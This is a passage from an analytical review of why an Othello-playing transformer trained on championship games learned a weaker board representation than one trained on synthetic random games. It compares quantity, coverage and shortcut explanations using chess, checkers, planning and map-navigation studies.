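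Karvonen's untrained networks provide a rough baseline for the matched comparison at 500,000 games. Suppose a probe can reach roughly 75% accuracy on human chess without any help from training. The human-trained model's 90.1% then covers about three-fifths of the distance between that floor and 100%. The 84.2% of the model trained on random games would cover the same share if its floor were about 60%. That floor is plausible because at least half the squares are empty in every chess position, and the longer random games leave more time for captures. The calculation can't settle the matter, since the baseline is rough and comes from a different set-up, but it shows that the human-trained model's lead could be mostly an effect of easier test positions. Even so, training on 500,000 human games did no obvious harm compared with training on 500,000 random ones.

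Karvonen's experiment shows that a network can learn a good board representation from a large collection of human games, but not that having too few games caused the weaker representations in Othello. To show that, he would have had to train the same chess network on about 130,000 human games and find a weak board representation, and preferably run the same test with random games. He also used chess instead of Othello, and a chess board may be easier to track.

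A probe score near the ceiling on human games can also hide real differences in how well networks track the board. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) trained several kinds of network on 10 million Lichess games to output the correct board after every move, so they did not have to learn it indirectly by predicting moves. Their accuracy on new human games largely levelled off at about 18 million parameters, but tests on random games of the same lengths still separated better networks from worse ones at about 43 million. More championship games might therefore bring H(*n*) down to 1.7 without giving the model a board representation as dependable as the synthetic model's.

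### Othello with more and fewer games

Yuan and Søgaard varied the number of games in Othello itself and measured how often a model's top choice for the next move was illegal. Each of their seven families of language model appears in the results both with and without pretraining, meaning earlier training on ordinary language. Othello games nearly always last about 60 moves whoever plays them, so equal numbers of games also mean nearly equal numbers of moves. The table gives the lowest and highest error among the seven families, in per cent:

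| Training games | Human, no pretraining | Human, pretrained | Random, no pretraining | Random, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20.9–49.8 | 16.8–54.0 | 35.6–73.6 | 33.8–77.2 |
| 20,000 | 4.8–17.7 | 4.8–19.7 | 23.7–37.8 | 25.4–41.5 |
| About 113,000 | 3.6–5.7 | 3.3–13.7 | – | – |
| 200,000 | – | – | 13.6–21.2 | 18.2–45.0 |
| 2 million | – | – | 7.7–16.3 | 7.6–16.6 |
| About 23.8 million | – | – | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |

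With all the data, models trained on championship games make illegal moves 3.3% to 13.7% of the time, and models trained on synthetic games do so less than 0.1% of the time. Much of the spread among the championship models comes from pretraining. Without pretraining, all seven model families have error rates between 3.6% and 5.7%, close to the 5.17% that Li and colleagues found. The two highest rates, 13.6% and 13.7%, come from pretrained versions of the older models GPT-2 and Bart. Yuan and Søgaard suggest that knowledge of language may bias a model or interfere with its learning of the rules. On the full synthetic dataset, pretraining makes no visible difference.

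When both training sets contain 20,000 games, every model family makes fewer illegal moves after training on human games than after training on random ones, with or without pretraining. Training on 113,000 human games also leads to fewer illegal moves than training on 2 million random games in all fourteen cases. The models trained on random games overtake those trained on human games only when they have more than 2 million games.

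GPT-2 without pretraining, the closest relative of the network that Li and colleagues used, shows how this affects the equation at the start of the section when errors are illegal moves instead of misread squares. With the full datasets, the error rate is about 5.5 percentage points higher after training on human games than after training on random ones. Training on random games gave an error of 26.8% at 20,000 games and 13.6% at 200,000, so the error at 113,000 games, the size of the human dataset, would presumably lie between those figures. Human games therefore put the model at least 8 points ahead at equal size, but the greater number of random games more than offsets that lead.

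The strict quantity account, in which it makes no difference who played the games, therefore fails on this measure. This strengthens the looser claim that the championship model was trained on too few games. The model trained on random games did better, but not because each game taught it more. If Li and colleagues had trained both models on 113,000 games, the championship model would very probably have made fewer illegal moves than the other.

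Yuan and Søgaard did not measure whether it would also have had the more readable board. They compared the models' internal states with one another, which shows whether two models organise the game similarly but not how accurately either encodes the squares. A low illegal-move rate can also overstate how well a model trained on human games tracks the board. They tested each model on new games of the kind it was trained on, and a model that recognises a familiar position can pick the popular reply, which is sure to be legal, without encoding the rest of the board.

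The error on human games was still falling at the end of the range. Between 20,000 and 113,000 games, illegal moves fell to about a third in six of the seven families without pretraining. If GPT-2 kept improving at the same rate, its error would reach about 0.2% at 20 million games. That estimate deserves little weight because it extends a line through two points far beyond them, but the data show no sign that the championship model had reached its limit in choosing single legal moves.

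Yuan and Søgaard also ran a harder test, in which the models generated two moves in a row. On the championship data, GPT-2's error fell only from 34.7% with 20,000 games to 28.1% with all of them, and the error of Flan-T5, another of the seven model families, rose from 20.8% to 21.9%. With all the random games, the two models had errors of 5.2% and 2.8%. The championship models' errors increase far more from one move to two than they would if each move had its own small chance of being illegal, in which case GPT-2's 5.6% error on single moves would become about 11%. More human games seem to help less on this test, which a shortage of games alone does not explain.

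The models trained on random games did not improve smoothly either. A tenfold increase from 200,000 to 2 million games lowered GPT-2's error only from 13.6% to 10.4%, but the next twelvefold increase lowered it to below 0.1%. The networks may have learned to track flips fairly suddenly during that last increase, or the longer training on the full dataset may have made the difference. In either case, the championship model may not have reached the point at which the synthetic model became good. Individual figures deserve some caution, since error rises with more data in a few cases. For example, pretrained Flan-T5's error rose from 25.4% to 45.0% when the number of random games increased from 20,000 to 200,000.

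### The awkward case of checkers

Checkers should be a good test of the quantity account, because the human and random datasets differ in size even more than in Othello. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained networks on 22,607 human games and on 16 million random ones, about 700 times as many. The largest networks had 8 layers and 25 million parameters and learned to predict the next character of a written game.

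The test of play counted the legal moves each network made before its first mistake in a game. The human-trained network with 8 layers made 4,808 legal moves over 100 games, with no illegal moves. The network trained on random games made only about 100 legal moves, or about one per game if it also played 100 games. Yet probes read the board about equally well from both. They were right on 86.6% of squares at the best layer of the human-trained network and 87.2% at the best layer of the other, against 75.7% for an untrained network. These figures cover only the 32 squares used in checkers, so the probe for each trained network misread about four squares on average.

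This result seems to count against the quantity account. Training on seven hundred times as many games made the board almost no easier to read from the network, and far fewer of the network's moves were legal. But a network that cannot produce a second legal move after training on 16 million games probably has some problem other than the kind of play it learned from.

Strict scoring is part of the explanation. A single wrong character ends a game, and a game can be nearly 400 characters long. A network that gets 99% of its characters right would complete a game of that length only about 2% of the time. But at roughly eight characters per move, it would make around a dozen legal moves before its first error. A network that fails after one move must be getting something like one character in twelve wrong.

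Tokenization may also have made the task harder. In Othello-GPT, each move is one token. The checkers networks had to produce moves such as "10-15" and "7x14x21" one character at a time from a vocabulary of 17, keep the move numbers in order, and predict after each square whether a capture continued. With random play, they had to do this while the moves themselves were as unpredictable as the rules allow. Character-level tokens cannot be the whole problem, though, because Karvonen's chess networks also used them, under nearly the same training settings, and played legally.

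Unstable training is the more likely cause. Joshi and colleagues found that training on human games was much more stable, but even there a 2-layer network did badly for a long time. It produced 256 legal moves after 1,000 training steps, only one or two after 5,000 to 50,000 steps, and 4,693 after 600,000. Stopping at step 50,000 would have suggested that it could not learn checkers. The 8-layer network trained on random games may have been in a similar state when its training ended. Its probe results also look odd, because probes read the board no more accurately from its first three layers than from an untrained network, and accuracy then jumps from 75% to 87% within two layers.

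The human-trained network's perfect record of legal moves may reflect memorisation. Both networks trained for 600,000 steps of 100 sequences. If a sequence corresponds to one game, that is about 2,700 passes through the human games and four through the random ones. A network that sees a game thousands of times can memorise it, and a copied game is automatically legal. Karvonen checked for copying in chess and found that, in a random sample of 100 games his model played, every one differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn. Joshi and colleagues report no such check. Without memorisation, it would be surprising for a network to play only legal moves when a probe misreads four squares in 32.

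The checkers study removes one confound in the chess comparison, because both of its networks received the same number of weight updates. The board could be read equally well from both, even though they were trained on different numbers of games. Perhaps the amount of training affects how readable the board is more than the number of different games does, at least on familiar kinds of play. Because of the training problems, this is only a suspicion, but it is a reason to hold training steps equal in future comparisons.

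### Why Othello may need more games than chess

The number of games that is enough in chess is a poor guide to the number needed in Othello, because the board is much easier to follow from a list of moves in chess. This is true even though Othello has simpler rules. Li and colleagues chose Othello partly because its rules and board are much simpler than those of chess, while it still has far too many possible games to memorise.

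In the chess notation that Toshniwal and colleagues used, each move names the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. If a game includes g1f3 and later f3e5, a network can find out what stands on e5 by looking for the last move that ended there. That move started on f3, and the piece on f3 came from g1, where a white knight begins the game. Each step requires searching the earlier moves for the name of a square, which is the kind of lookup that a transformer's attention heads can do. Most chess moves change only the two squares they name. The few exceptions include castling, which also moves a rook.

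Karvonen's networks received slightly less information, because "Nf3" gives the piece and its destination but usually not the square it came from. The network has to work out which square is now empty, but the notation shows directly which piece is on f3.

The record of an Othello move gives the square played but not the discs flipped, and which discs flip depends on colours set by earlier flips. A disc's colour therefore can't be worked out by tracing back through a few recorded squares. Errors are also likely to spread more in Othello than in chess. A network that has one disc's colour wrong may misjudge the next flip along that line and get further discs wrong. In chess, a piece that arrives on a square replaces whatever was there, so an old error about that square no longer matters.

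The illegal-move rates fit this reasoning. After training on 2 million random games, Yuan and Søgaard's Othello models still chose illegal moves 7.6% to 16.6% of the time, while Balogh and Jelasity's chess model did so less than 1% of the time. The chess games contained about 60% more moves, and the networks and training differed, but those differences seem too small to explain a ninefold or greater gap. If Othello needs so many more games than chess, 112,000 human games were very few. Karvonen's success with 16 million games does not mean that the championship model would have needed that many, or that 16 million would have been enough.

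Checkers is closer to chess in this respect, because its notation names the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, and a captured piece stands between them. Following the board should therefore be easier than in Othello. This is another reason to attribute the failure of the network trained on 16 million random checkers games to its training rather than to a shortage of games.

How much data a model needs depends as much on the network's design and the measure of success as on the game. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) compares two transformer designs on blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about stacking blocks. One design needed 1,000 example sequences to reach perfect accuracy in planning, but 5,000 to exceed 90% accuracy on its prediction test and 100,000 to reach 99.9%. The other did poorly with fewer than 50,000 sequences. It was also less accurate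 on its own training examples when there were few of them, so overfitting does not explain its poor results. The paper's explanation is that larger and more varied data make training less likely to get stuck in a poor solution.

The championship model's small dataset may similarly have left it with a rough method for tracking discs that further training on the same games would not improve. If so, more games would help partly through their number and partly through their variety, and adding ordinary tournament games would have a different effect from adding unusual ones.

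## Do human games cover too few positions and moves?

Human games may cover too few positions (state coverage) or too few of the legal moves in those positions (action coverage). They may also rarely include situations where special rules apply.

### Positions, moves and rare events

Any set of Othello games, human or synthetic, covers only a tiny fraction of the game's positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) cites an estimate of about 10^28 possible positions. The synthetic model trained on about 1.2 billion, or roughly one in 10^19, and still learned to represent nearly the whole board. A network can therefore learn the board without seeing most positions, as long as it sees enough variety to learn a way of tracking flips that works in positions it hasn't seen.

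The two datasets differ more clearly early in the game. Takizawa found 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, which arise after ten moves, counting mirror images and rotations as one. Each game passes through at most one of these positions, so the 112,000 championship games can include at most 3.8% of them. The true share must be lower because many games follow the same openings. Twenty million random games average about seven visits per position, though the visits are not spread evenly.

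Action coverage can be low even in a position that occurs often in the games. Suppose 50 tournament games reach a position with ten legal moves, and the players only choose three of them. From this position alone, a network cannot tell the other seven from illegal moves. It could still learn from similar positions that they are legal, unless players avoid the same sort of move everywhere, as they might with moves that give away a corner.

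Similar positions matter because most positions after the opening probably occur in only one game. The data then shows only one legal move for each of these positions, so action coverage counted by exact position is about one in ten for both human and random games. But random games will show every common type of legal move in some similar position, while human games may consistently leave out certain types.

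The forced pass is a rare rule event that lets the other player move twice in a row. Othello-GPT's vocabulary has no token for a pass, so the move list doesn't record it. A network that tells "mine" from "yours" by counting odd and even moves will get every disc wrong after a single pass. To avoid this, it has to infer from the board that a player could not move, which it can hardly learn from games without passes. Counting the passes in the championship and synthetic games would show whether this matters for the gap between the two models.

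### Why more games of the same kind add less

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a game of a certain kind passes through position *i*. After *n* independent games, the expected number of different positions visited is

Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ]

and the next game adds, on average,

Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ

The second sum shrinks as *n* grows. Early games cover the common positions, and later games mostly repeat them. This is true of random games too, but human games are much more concentrated in a few openings.

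A position that occurs in one game in a million has about an 11% chance of appearing in 112,000 games and is almost certain to appear in 20 million. More tournament games would therefore add such rare positions, but no realistic number of games would cover the positions and moves that tournament players practically never produce.

Perotti, Jo and colleagues (2013), in *Innovation and nested preferential growth in chess playing behavior*, measured this slowdown in about 1.4 million chess games played between 1998 and 2007. They added the games one by one to a tree and counted the different lines, meaning sequences of moves from the start of the game. In all but the smallest collections, the number of different lines of *d* moves grew roughly in proportion to *t* raised to the power 1 − 0.85^*d*, where *t* is the number of games. White's and Black's moves each count as one. The formula gives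 these growth rates:

| Length of line, in moves | Exponent | Increase when games double | Increase when games grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 1.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.4 times | 3.0 times |
| 9 | 0.77 | 1.7 times | 5.9 times |
| 16 | 0.93 | 1.9 times | 8.4 times |

The slowdown is strong in the first few moves and has almost disappeared by move 16, where most additional games bring a new line. Extra human games therefore repeat earlier openings but then follow new lines. The figures somewhat overstate the growth in positions, because different lines can lead to the same position.

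Perotti and colleagues also found that when a game reached a line that players had already followed *n* times, the probability that it continued with a new move was about *n*^−0.88, which is 13% after 10 visits, 1.7% after 100 and 0.2% after 1,000. Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of action coverage of roughly 7 different continuations after 100 visits, 11 after 1,000 and 17 after 10,000. Random play in a position with 32 legal moves, about the average in chess, would cover around 31 of them after 100 visits. The estimate is rough because it applies one average formula to all positions, but it suggests that human games cover the legal moves very slowly, even in positions that players reach thousands of times.

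Concentration on a few openings appears in more than one collection of games. Blasius and Tönjes (2007), in *Zipf law in the popularity distribution of chess openings*, found that the popularity of chess openings follows a power law, with a few lines extremely common and many rare. *Weiqi games as a tree* (2015) reports the same pattern in Go, so Othello openings plausibly follow it too.

### How soon human games leave known openings

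Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, measured how long chess players stay within known openings. They compared 76,562 games from 2008 with a chess program's catalogue of opening moves and recorded when a player first departed from it. On average, this happened after 16.8 moves of a 78.7-move game, or about a fifth of the way through. The average rose with skill, from 14.3 moves for the weakest players in the sample, who were about average club strength, to 18.0 for masters.

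About four-fifths of a typical chess game therefore lies outside the catalogued openings. If Othello is similar, repeated openings can explain only a small part of the championship model's weaker board representation. For poor coverage to explain the rest, later positions would have to be too similar, even though they are new, because strong players keep aiming for the same advantages and avoiding the same mistakes. None of these chess studies measures that similarity.

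Chassy and Gobet cite earlier estimates that a chess position has 32.3 legal moves on average, and that a master might play only 1.76 of them. If so, a collection of master games would leave out most of the legal moves in nearly every position, in the middle of the game as well as in the opening.

Weaker players may provide better coverage. According to *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2023), beginners playing White vary their first move more than stronger players do. The paper measures variety within each player's own games, so a group of experts with different favourite openings could still cover a wide range. But if weaker players also vary their later moves more, Karvonen's chess networks had an advantage besides the size of their dataset. They learned from games on a website open to anyone, while the championship Othello model learned from tournament games. The players' mistakes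 may therefore have contributed to the chess networks' success with 16 million human games.

### Removing a quarter of the game tree

Li and colleagues directly tested one form of low state coverage by training Othello-GPT on 20 million random games, none of which opened with C5. Othello has only four legal first moves, so this removed a quarter of the game tree. The model's top predicted move was illegal 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the model trained on all four openings.

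Li and colleagues describe replacing only the training set, so about a quarter of the test games presumably still began with C5. If all the additional errors occurred in those games, the error rate there would be about 0.05%. The model therefore almost always chose a legal move, even in games that began with a move it had never seen as an opening. This rules out the simplest version of the coverage account, in which a network can handle only the openings it has seen.

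The result is much weaker evidence about human games. The remaining games were still random, so after the first move they contained all sorts of legal moves, including terrible ones. A network could learn from them how discs flip around C5, because players often place a disc there later. Human games have a different sort of gap, because players leave out certain types of move throughout the game.

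Skewing the dataset also removed fewer positions than it might seem, because different openings can lead to the same position. For example, C5, C6, D6 leads to the same board as D6, C6, C5. Both orders leave Black with discs on C5 and D6 and White with one on C6, and the disc on D5 flips three times and ends up black. Only the first order was missing from the training data. Li and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in a footnote.

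The four openings are also mirror images or rotations of one another, so removing C5 left three equivalent openings in the training data. The network still had to generalise somewhat to succeed, because it starts with no knowledge of this symmetry. The experiment measured only illegal moves, and without a probe we can't tell whether the board became harder to read.

### Random and optimal plans

A planning experiment offers a closer comparison, because it kept the number of training examples equal while changing how the actions were chosen. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) started with Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model that Google had trained on text and code. They trained it further on written plans, each with a starting state, a goal and a sequence of valid actions leading from the starting state to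 the goal.

The plans came from two puzzles. In Blocksworld, an arm moves blocks one at a time to build a required arrangement, and the training problems had three to five blocks. In Logistics, an aeroplane delivers three or four packages between locations. For each puzzle, Emami and colleagues prepared three datasets:

- Optimal plans came from a planning program that looks for an efficient route to the goal.
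- Random walks chose uniformly among the valid actions at each step, and the state in which a walk ended became its goal.
- Non-repeating walks were random walks that could not return to a state they had already visited. The paper calls them "random walk++".

Plain random walks often reverse the move they just made, such as by picking up a block and putting it straight back. In random walks of up to 11 steps, the median walk visited only 80% as many different states as its length would allow, and the worst visited 40%. Emami and colleagues designed the non-repeating walks to improve state coverage. They then cut both random datasets to match the number of optimal plans, which was 21,851 for Blocksworld and about 16,200 for Logistics.

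All three kinds of training produced good planners. On 166 new problems of the same size for each puzzle, between 97% and 100% of plans reached the goal. The researchers then stopped each successful plan at a random step and listed every possible next action, valid or invalid. They checked whether the model gave all the valid actions higher probabilities than all the invalid ones. This is a strict test, since a single invalid action ranked above a valid one counts as failure. The table shows the results alongside those for Blocksworld problems with six blocks, one more than the models had seen in training, all in per cent:

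| Training plans | All valid actions ranked first, Blocksworld | All valid actions ranked first, Logistics | Goal reached, six blocks | All actions valid, six blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 9 | 4 | 59 | 64 |
| Random walks | 80 | 82 | 0 | 72 |
| Non-repeating walks | 36 | 33 | 53 | 53 |

The walks designed for better state coverage did much worse than plain random walks at ranking valid actions, but much better at reaching goals in larger problems. The ban on revisiting states explains the poorer ranking, as Emami and colleagues suggest. After the arm picks up a block from the table, putting it back is a valid action, but non-repeating walks never include it. A model that imitates those walks perfectly should therefore give that action almost no probability. Improving state coverage can evidently reduce action coverage.

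The ranking also depends on the goal, which the model receives at the start of each plan. A plain random walk can take any valid action and undo it later, so almost any action is compatible with almost any goal. Non-repeating walks allow fewer detours, and optimal plans allow almost none. This could explain the order of the scores even if the models encode the same information about the rules.

Linear probes support that interpretation. They predicted from the activations whether an action was valid, and by the middle layers their F1 scores were close to the maximum for all three kinds of training. (F1 falls if a probe misses valid actions or accepts invalid ones.) The models trained on optimal plans therefore contained information about which actions were valid, but their probabilities did not reflect it. Some of that information may come from Gemma's earlier training on text and code.

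In another version of the experiment, Emami and colleagues trained the models to write out the new state after each action, but this did not fix the ranking either. The models trained on optimal plans passed the ranking test in 19% of Blocksworld cases and 4% of Logistics cases, compared with 83% and 79% for those trained on random walks. Missing information about the state therefore does not seem to explain why the models trained on optimal plans failed.

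For the Othello puzzle, this means low action coverage can ruin a model's list of legal moves while leaving a probe's score high. The coverage account has to explain a lower probe score, and Emami's validity probes don't support it there, but they test only whether an action is valid, not the whole state. The paper also probes for individual facts about the state, but shows those results only for models trained on random walks. Those probes detected almost perfectly whether the arm was empty, but did much worse on which block was on top of which. It remains unknown whether training on optimal plans would have made these facts harder to detect.

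Before the researchers reduced the datasets, both kinds of random walk had 1,013 distinct goal states in Blocksworld and about 3,000 in Logistics, while the optimal plans had only 500 and 320. The variety of goals could therefore partly explain the difference between optimal and random training, but not the difference between the two kinds of random walk, which had the same number of goals.

The figure of 1,013 is the total number of possible states. Three, four and five blocks can form 22, 125 and 866 states respectively, counting those in which the arm holds a block. Both kinds of random walk had therefore ended at least once in every possible state. The reduced datasets probably kept nearly all of these states, since they still had more than 20 plans per goal on average. The non-repeating walks added states to individual plans but not to the dataset as a whole. The gap between 80% and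 36% therefore appeared even though both datasets covered essentially every state, which makes action coverage the likely cause.

Non-repeating walks probably worked in larger problems more because of the distance they covered than the number of states they visited. A walk that keeps undoing its steps tends to end near its starting point, so a model trained on it learns little about reaching distant goals. With six blocks, models trained on optimal plans did about as well as those trained on non-repeating walks, despite seeing fewer distinct goals. With ten blocks, models reached the goal in 6% of problems after training on optimal plans and in none after training on either kind of random walk. But plain random walks mainly taught models to obey the rules. After training on them, 58% of the ten-block plans contained only valid actions, compared with 10% for optimal plans and 4% for non-repeating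 walks.

### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues compared random and purposeful behaviour on a much larger scale, using a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". The networks learned to predict the next direction without access to the map.

One dataset contained the shortest routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. For another, Vafa and colleagues imitated traffic by randomly lengthening the streets in 50 different ways and finding the shortest routes each time. The last contained random walks, which started at random intersections and took a random available street at every step. The scores below use the same compression and distinction measures as the Othello tests, which check whether a model treats identical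 states alike and different states differently:

| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequences, millions | 2.9 | 30.6 | 90.6 |
| Tokens, billions | 0.12 | 1.68 | 4.74 |
| Parameters, millions | 89 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Current intersection read by a linear probe | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
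| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

All three models nearly always chose a real street as their next step. But the probe failed to identify the current intersection in 8% or 9% of cases for the models trained on shortest routes, and only 1% for the model trained on random walks. This pattern is much like the one in Othello.

Vafa and colleagues did not control for quantity, and their random-walk dataset was about 31 times as large as their dataset of shortest routes. Quantity is still unlikely to explain most of the difference. Scores hardly changed between shortest routes and noisy shortest routes, even though the noisy dataset had ten times as many sequences and was used to train a much larger model. They jumped between noisy routes and random walks, where the number of sequences only tripled. The noisy-route model also trained on more tokens in total, about 8.4 billion against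 4.7 billion, because it went through its data five times and the random-walk model only once.

The shortest routes contain about 110 million steps, or more than 10,000 per street on average, so unvisited streets are not an obvious explanation either, though taxis use some streets far more than others. But these routes lack variety in the steps towards a given destination. From any one intersection, the shortest route usually continues in a single direction, while random walks take every available street.

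As in Othello, the compression and distinction measures favour the model trained on random data, because they use random walks to reach each test point and exclude any direction with a probability below 1%. The cutoff does not explain the whole gap, however. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it to 0.01%, distinction recall was still only 0.29 for models trained on shortest routes and 0.34 for those trained on noisy routes, against 0.97 for random walks.

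Detours exposed the same weakness. The researchers let each model give directions but sometimes replaced its chosen turn with another valid one that still left a way to the destination. When they replaced 1% of turns at random, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% for the model trained on shortest routes. With around 38 turns per route, roughly a third of the routes would have contained at least one detour, so a single detour seems to have been enough to invalidate most of them. The noisy model's share fell further, from 96% to 52%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were detours.

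Even the model trained on random walks did not learn a fully consistent map. Its compression precision was only 0.50, and a map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its directions contained streets with impossible orientations. Broad coverage evidently helped but was not enough, at least with this amount of training.

The experiment also does not show why random walks helped. They include more of the available turns, as the coverage explanation requires, but they also make the next turn much harder to predict. On a shortest route, a network can often predict the next direction from the destination and the last few turns, because efficient routes seldom double back. On a random walk, those clues are almost useless, and the network has to track its location to know which streets are available.

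## Can human moves be predicted without tracking the whole board?

According to the shortcut account, a network trained on human Othello games can predict moves fairly well without tracking every square, much as one trained on shortest routes can predict the next turn without tracking its exact location. Whether this is true depends on how much accuracy the network loses by ignoring part of the board.

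### What a shortcut costs

Let *H* be the history of a game, meaning all the moves so far, and let *M* be the next move. (This *H* is unrelated to the error curve H(*n*) used earlier.) Suppose a network predicts *M* only from a summary *f*(*H*), where *f* is any rule that turns a history into something simpler. The summary could be the last three moves, a rough count of the discs along each edge, or the full board.

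Even a network that makes the best possible use of its summary may pay a higher average penalty than a predictor that uses the whole history. The difference is

I(*M*; *H* | *f*(*H*)) = average of log [ *p*(*M* | *H*) / *p*(*M* | *f*(*H*)) ]

Here *p*(*M* | *H*) is the probability of the move played, given the whole history, and *p*(*M* | *f*(*H*)) is its probability given only the summary. The average is over all positions and moves in the games. The left side is the information about the next move that is in the history but not in the summary. It is never negative, and it is zero if the summary predicts the move as well as the history does. With natural logarithms it is measured in nats, and a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.

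According to the shortcut account, some summary of a human game so far predicts the next move almost as well as possible, even though it doesn't determine what is on every square. Training would therefore do little to make a network that uses this summary work out the rest of the board.

A useful shortcut must also be easier to compute than the board, which the definition does not yet require. The formula measures only how much accuracy is lost, and by that measure alone, even random play has a shortcut. If every legal move is equally likely, a list of the legal moves predicts the next move as well as the full board does, yet it does not determine the board, since different boards can have the same legal moves. But as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, legality in Othello depends on discs across the whole board, not on some simple feature of the last move.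 A network that needs the list therefore has to work out much of the board to get it.

### Two boards that differ in one disc

Suppose a network cannot tell apart two equally likely boards that differ in one disc. The player has nine legal moves on the first board, and the different disc on the second makes a tenth move legal as well.

Under random play, each move has probability 1/9 on the first board and 1/10 on the second. A network that can't tell the boards apart does best by averaging the two, which gives each of the nine shared moves about 0.1056 and the tenth move 0.05. On the first board, its extra loss is log(0.1111/0.1056), or about 0.051 nats. On the second, the extra loss averages 0.021 nats because the network gives the tenth move only half its true probability. Confusing the boards therefore raises the average loss by about 0.036 nats.

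Now suppose the tenth move is legal but terrible, so that human players choose it only 0.1% of the time, and that they otherwise play alike on both boards. The same calculation gives about 0.00035 nats, roughly a hundredth as much. The cost depends only on how often players choose the extra move when they can:

| How often players choose the tenth move when it is legal | Cost of confusing the boards, nats |
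|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00035 |
| 1% | 0.0035 |
| 10% (random play) | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

Human play gives a weaker signal than random play about discs that make unpopular moves legal, and a stronger signal about discs that make popular ones legal. The two effects can roughly cancel. In a position with ten legal moves, each dependent on a different disc, the extra prediction loss from being unsure about each disc separately adds up to 0.36 nats under random play, spread evenly over the ten discs. If players choose one of two favourites 90% of the time and share the other 10% among the remaining eight moves, the total is 0.41 nats, but over nine-tenths of it comes from the two discs that make the favourites legal.

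In this example, human play concentrates the benefit of tracking the board on a few squares without reducing the total benefit. A model trained on human games should therefore learn a partial board representation rather than none, as the championship model does.

The example also shows how hard it is to separate the shortcut explanation from data quantity and coverage. On these boards, the tenth move occurs about once in 20 visits in random games and once in 2,000 in human games. A small training set may not include the move at all, which is both a shortage of data and low action coverage.

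### Does good play depend on more of the board?

The main objection to the shortcut account is that strong players consider the whole position, so predicting their moves should take more knowledge of the board than predicting random moves. In the championship model's saliency maps, many squares affect the predicted move, which fits this view.

The objection is partly right, as a second version of the example shows. Suppose the same moves are legal on both boards, but the one disc that differs determines whether move X or move Y is better. Under random play, both boards produce the same distribution of moves, so confusing them adds nothing to the expected prediction loss. If human players always find the better move, confusing the boards adds 0.69 nats, the maximum for two equally likely boards. Even if players choose the better move only 80% of the time and the other move 20%, it adds 0.19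 nats, about five times the 0.036 from the random-play example.

The objection therefore refutes any general claim that human moves contain less information about the board, since they contain more about any disc that changes the players' minds. But it doesn't show that a network has to represent every disc. Players may look at all 64 squares and form only a few judgments, such as that the opponent is running out of safe moves. A network that roughly estimates those judgments will predict the players fairly well, and it may not need the exact colour of each disc to do so. The account depends on how much less accurately a network predicts moves from the best easily computed summary than from the full board, and we can't infer that from the fact that a player looked at a square.

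Some human moves can be predicted from very little of the board. In chess, players often answer a capture by recapturing on the same square, so the destination of the last move is a good clue to the destination of the next. Habits like this don't help predict random games, where a recapture is no more likely than any other legal move.

The chess models of Balogh and Jelasity show roughly how much human preferences narrow the choice of move. Their notation usually splits a move into two tokens, and their next-move model trained on Lichess games has a perplexity of 2.16 per token. Predicting a whole move is therefore about as hard as guessing among 2.16², or about five, equally likely moves. For the model trained on 10 million random games, the equivalent number is 5.76², or about 33, which is close to the average number of legal moves in a chess position. In a typical Lichess position, around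 thirty legal moves must therefore share rather little probability, so a network loses little by being unsure which of them are legal.

These perplexities do not show how the Lichess model narrows 33 candidate moves to five. It could rely on cues like recaptures, or it could represent the board in detail and predict well what players do in each position. The kind of shortcut in the first example requires low perplexity, but a perfect board representation would also produce low perplexity.

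### The argument that perfect play needs less

In the discussion under Nanda's reanalysis of Othello-GPT, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that a perfect player may need to know less about the board than a mediocre one. A reader had suggested training a network on legal moves first, freezing its weights, and then adding layers that learn to play well, so that the strong player would keep a complete representation of the board. Nanda replied that this might work, but that the final network could leave that representation unused if simpler heuristics were enough.

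Branwen expected the plan to fail in the limit of full optimisation. A system trained to maximise reward benefits from modelling the world only where doing so raises its reward. Othello has no hidden information and no chance, so a fully optimised player can drop every detail that doesn't affect winning, including details that someone has built in. Branwen imagined a version of Othello with a button marked "win" on the first turn. The optimal player presses it and never learns how discs flip. In the notation above, even an empty summary is enough to predict that player's moves perfectly.

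Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, doubted that real training gets close to this limit. He also pointed out that different networks can implement the same optimal policy, some with a model of the board and some with heuristics, so optimality alone does not determine how a network chooses its moves. Branwen accepted that most systems outside simple problems would never converge fully and would keep traces of their world models. But he thought Othello was simple enough for the effect to be visible already, and cited the championship model as a network that had discarded much of its representation of the game.

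This last step fails because the championship model started from random weights and had no earlier board representation to discard. Li and colleagues also trained it to predict tournament players' moves, including their mistakes, rather than to win. Details that are irrelevant to winning can still matter for that prediction. If ten moves all win, a model trained to maximise reward can pick any of them and ignore the differences, but a model trained to predict moves has to estimate how often players choose each one.

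Branwen's other example, the chess endgame database, also supports a narrower conclusion than he drew from it. Such a database plays perfectly without containing anything like a human concept of chess, but a program must supply the complete position to look up a move. The example therefore shows only that perfect endgame play doesn't require an understanding of the game.

Better play does not automatically require a fuller board representation, and that part of the argument holds. A network could predict the moves of very predictable players with almost no board representation, by memorising the few lines they follow. Tournament players are much less predictable than that after the opening.

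### Training on every legal move

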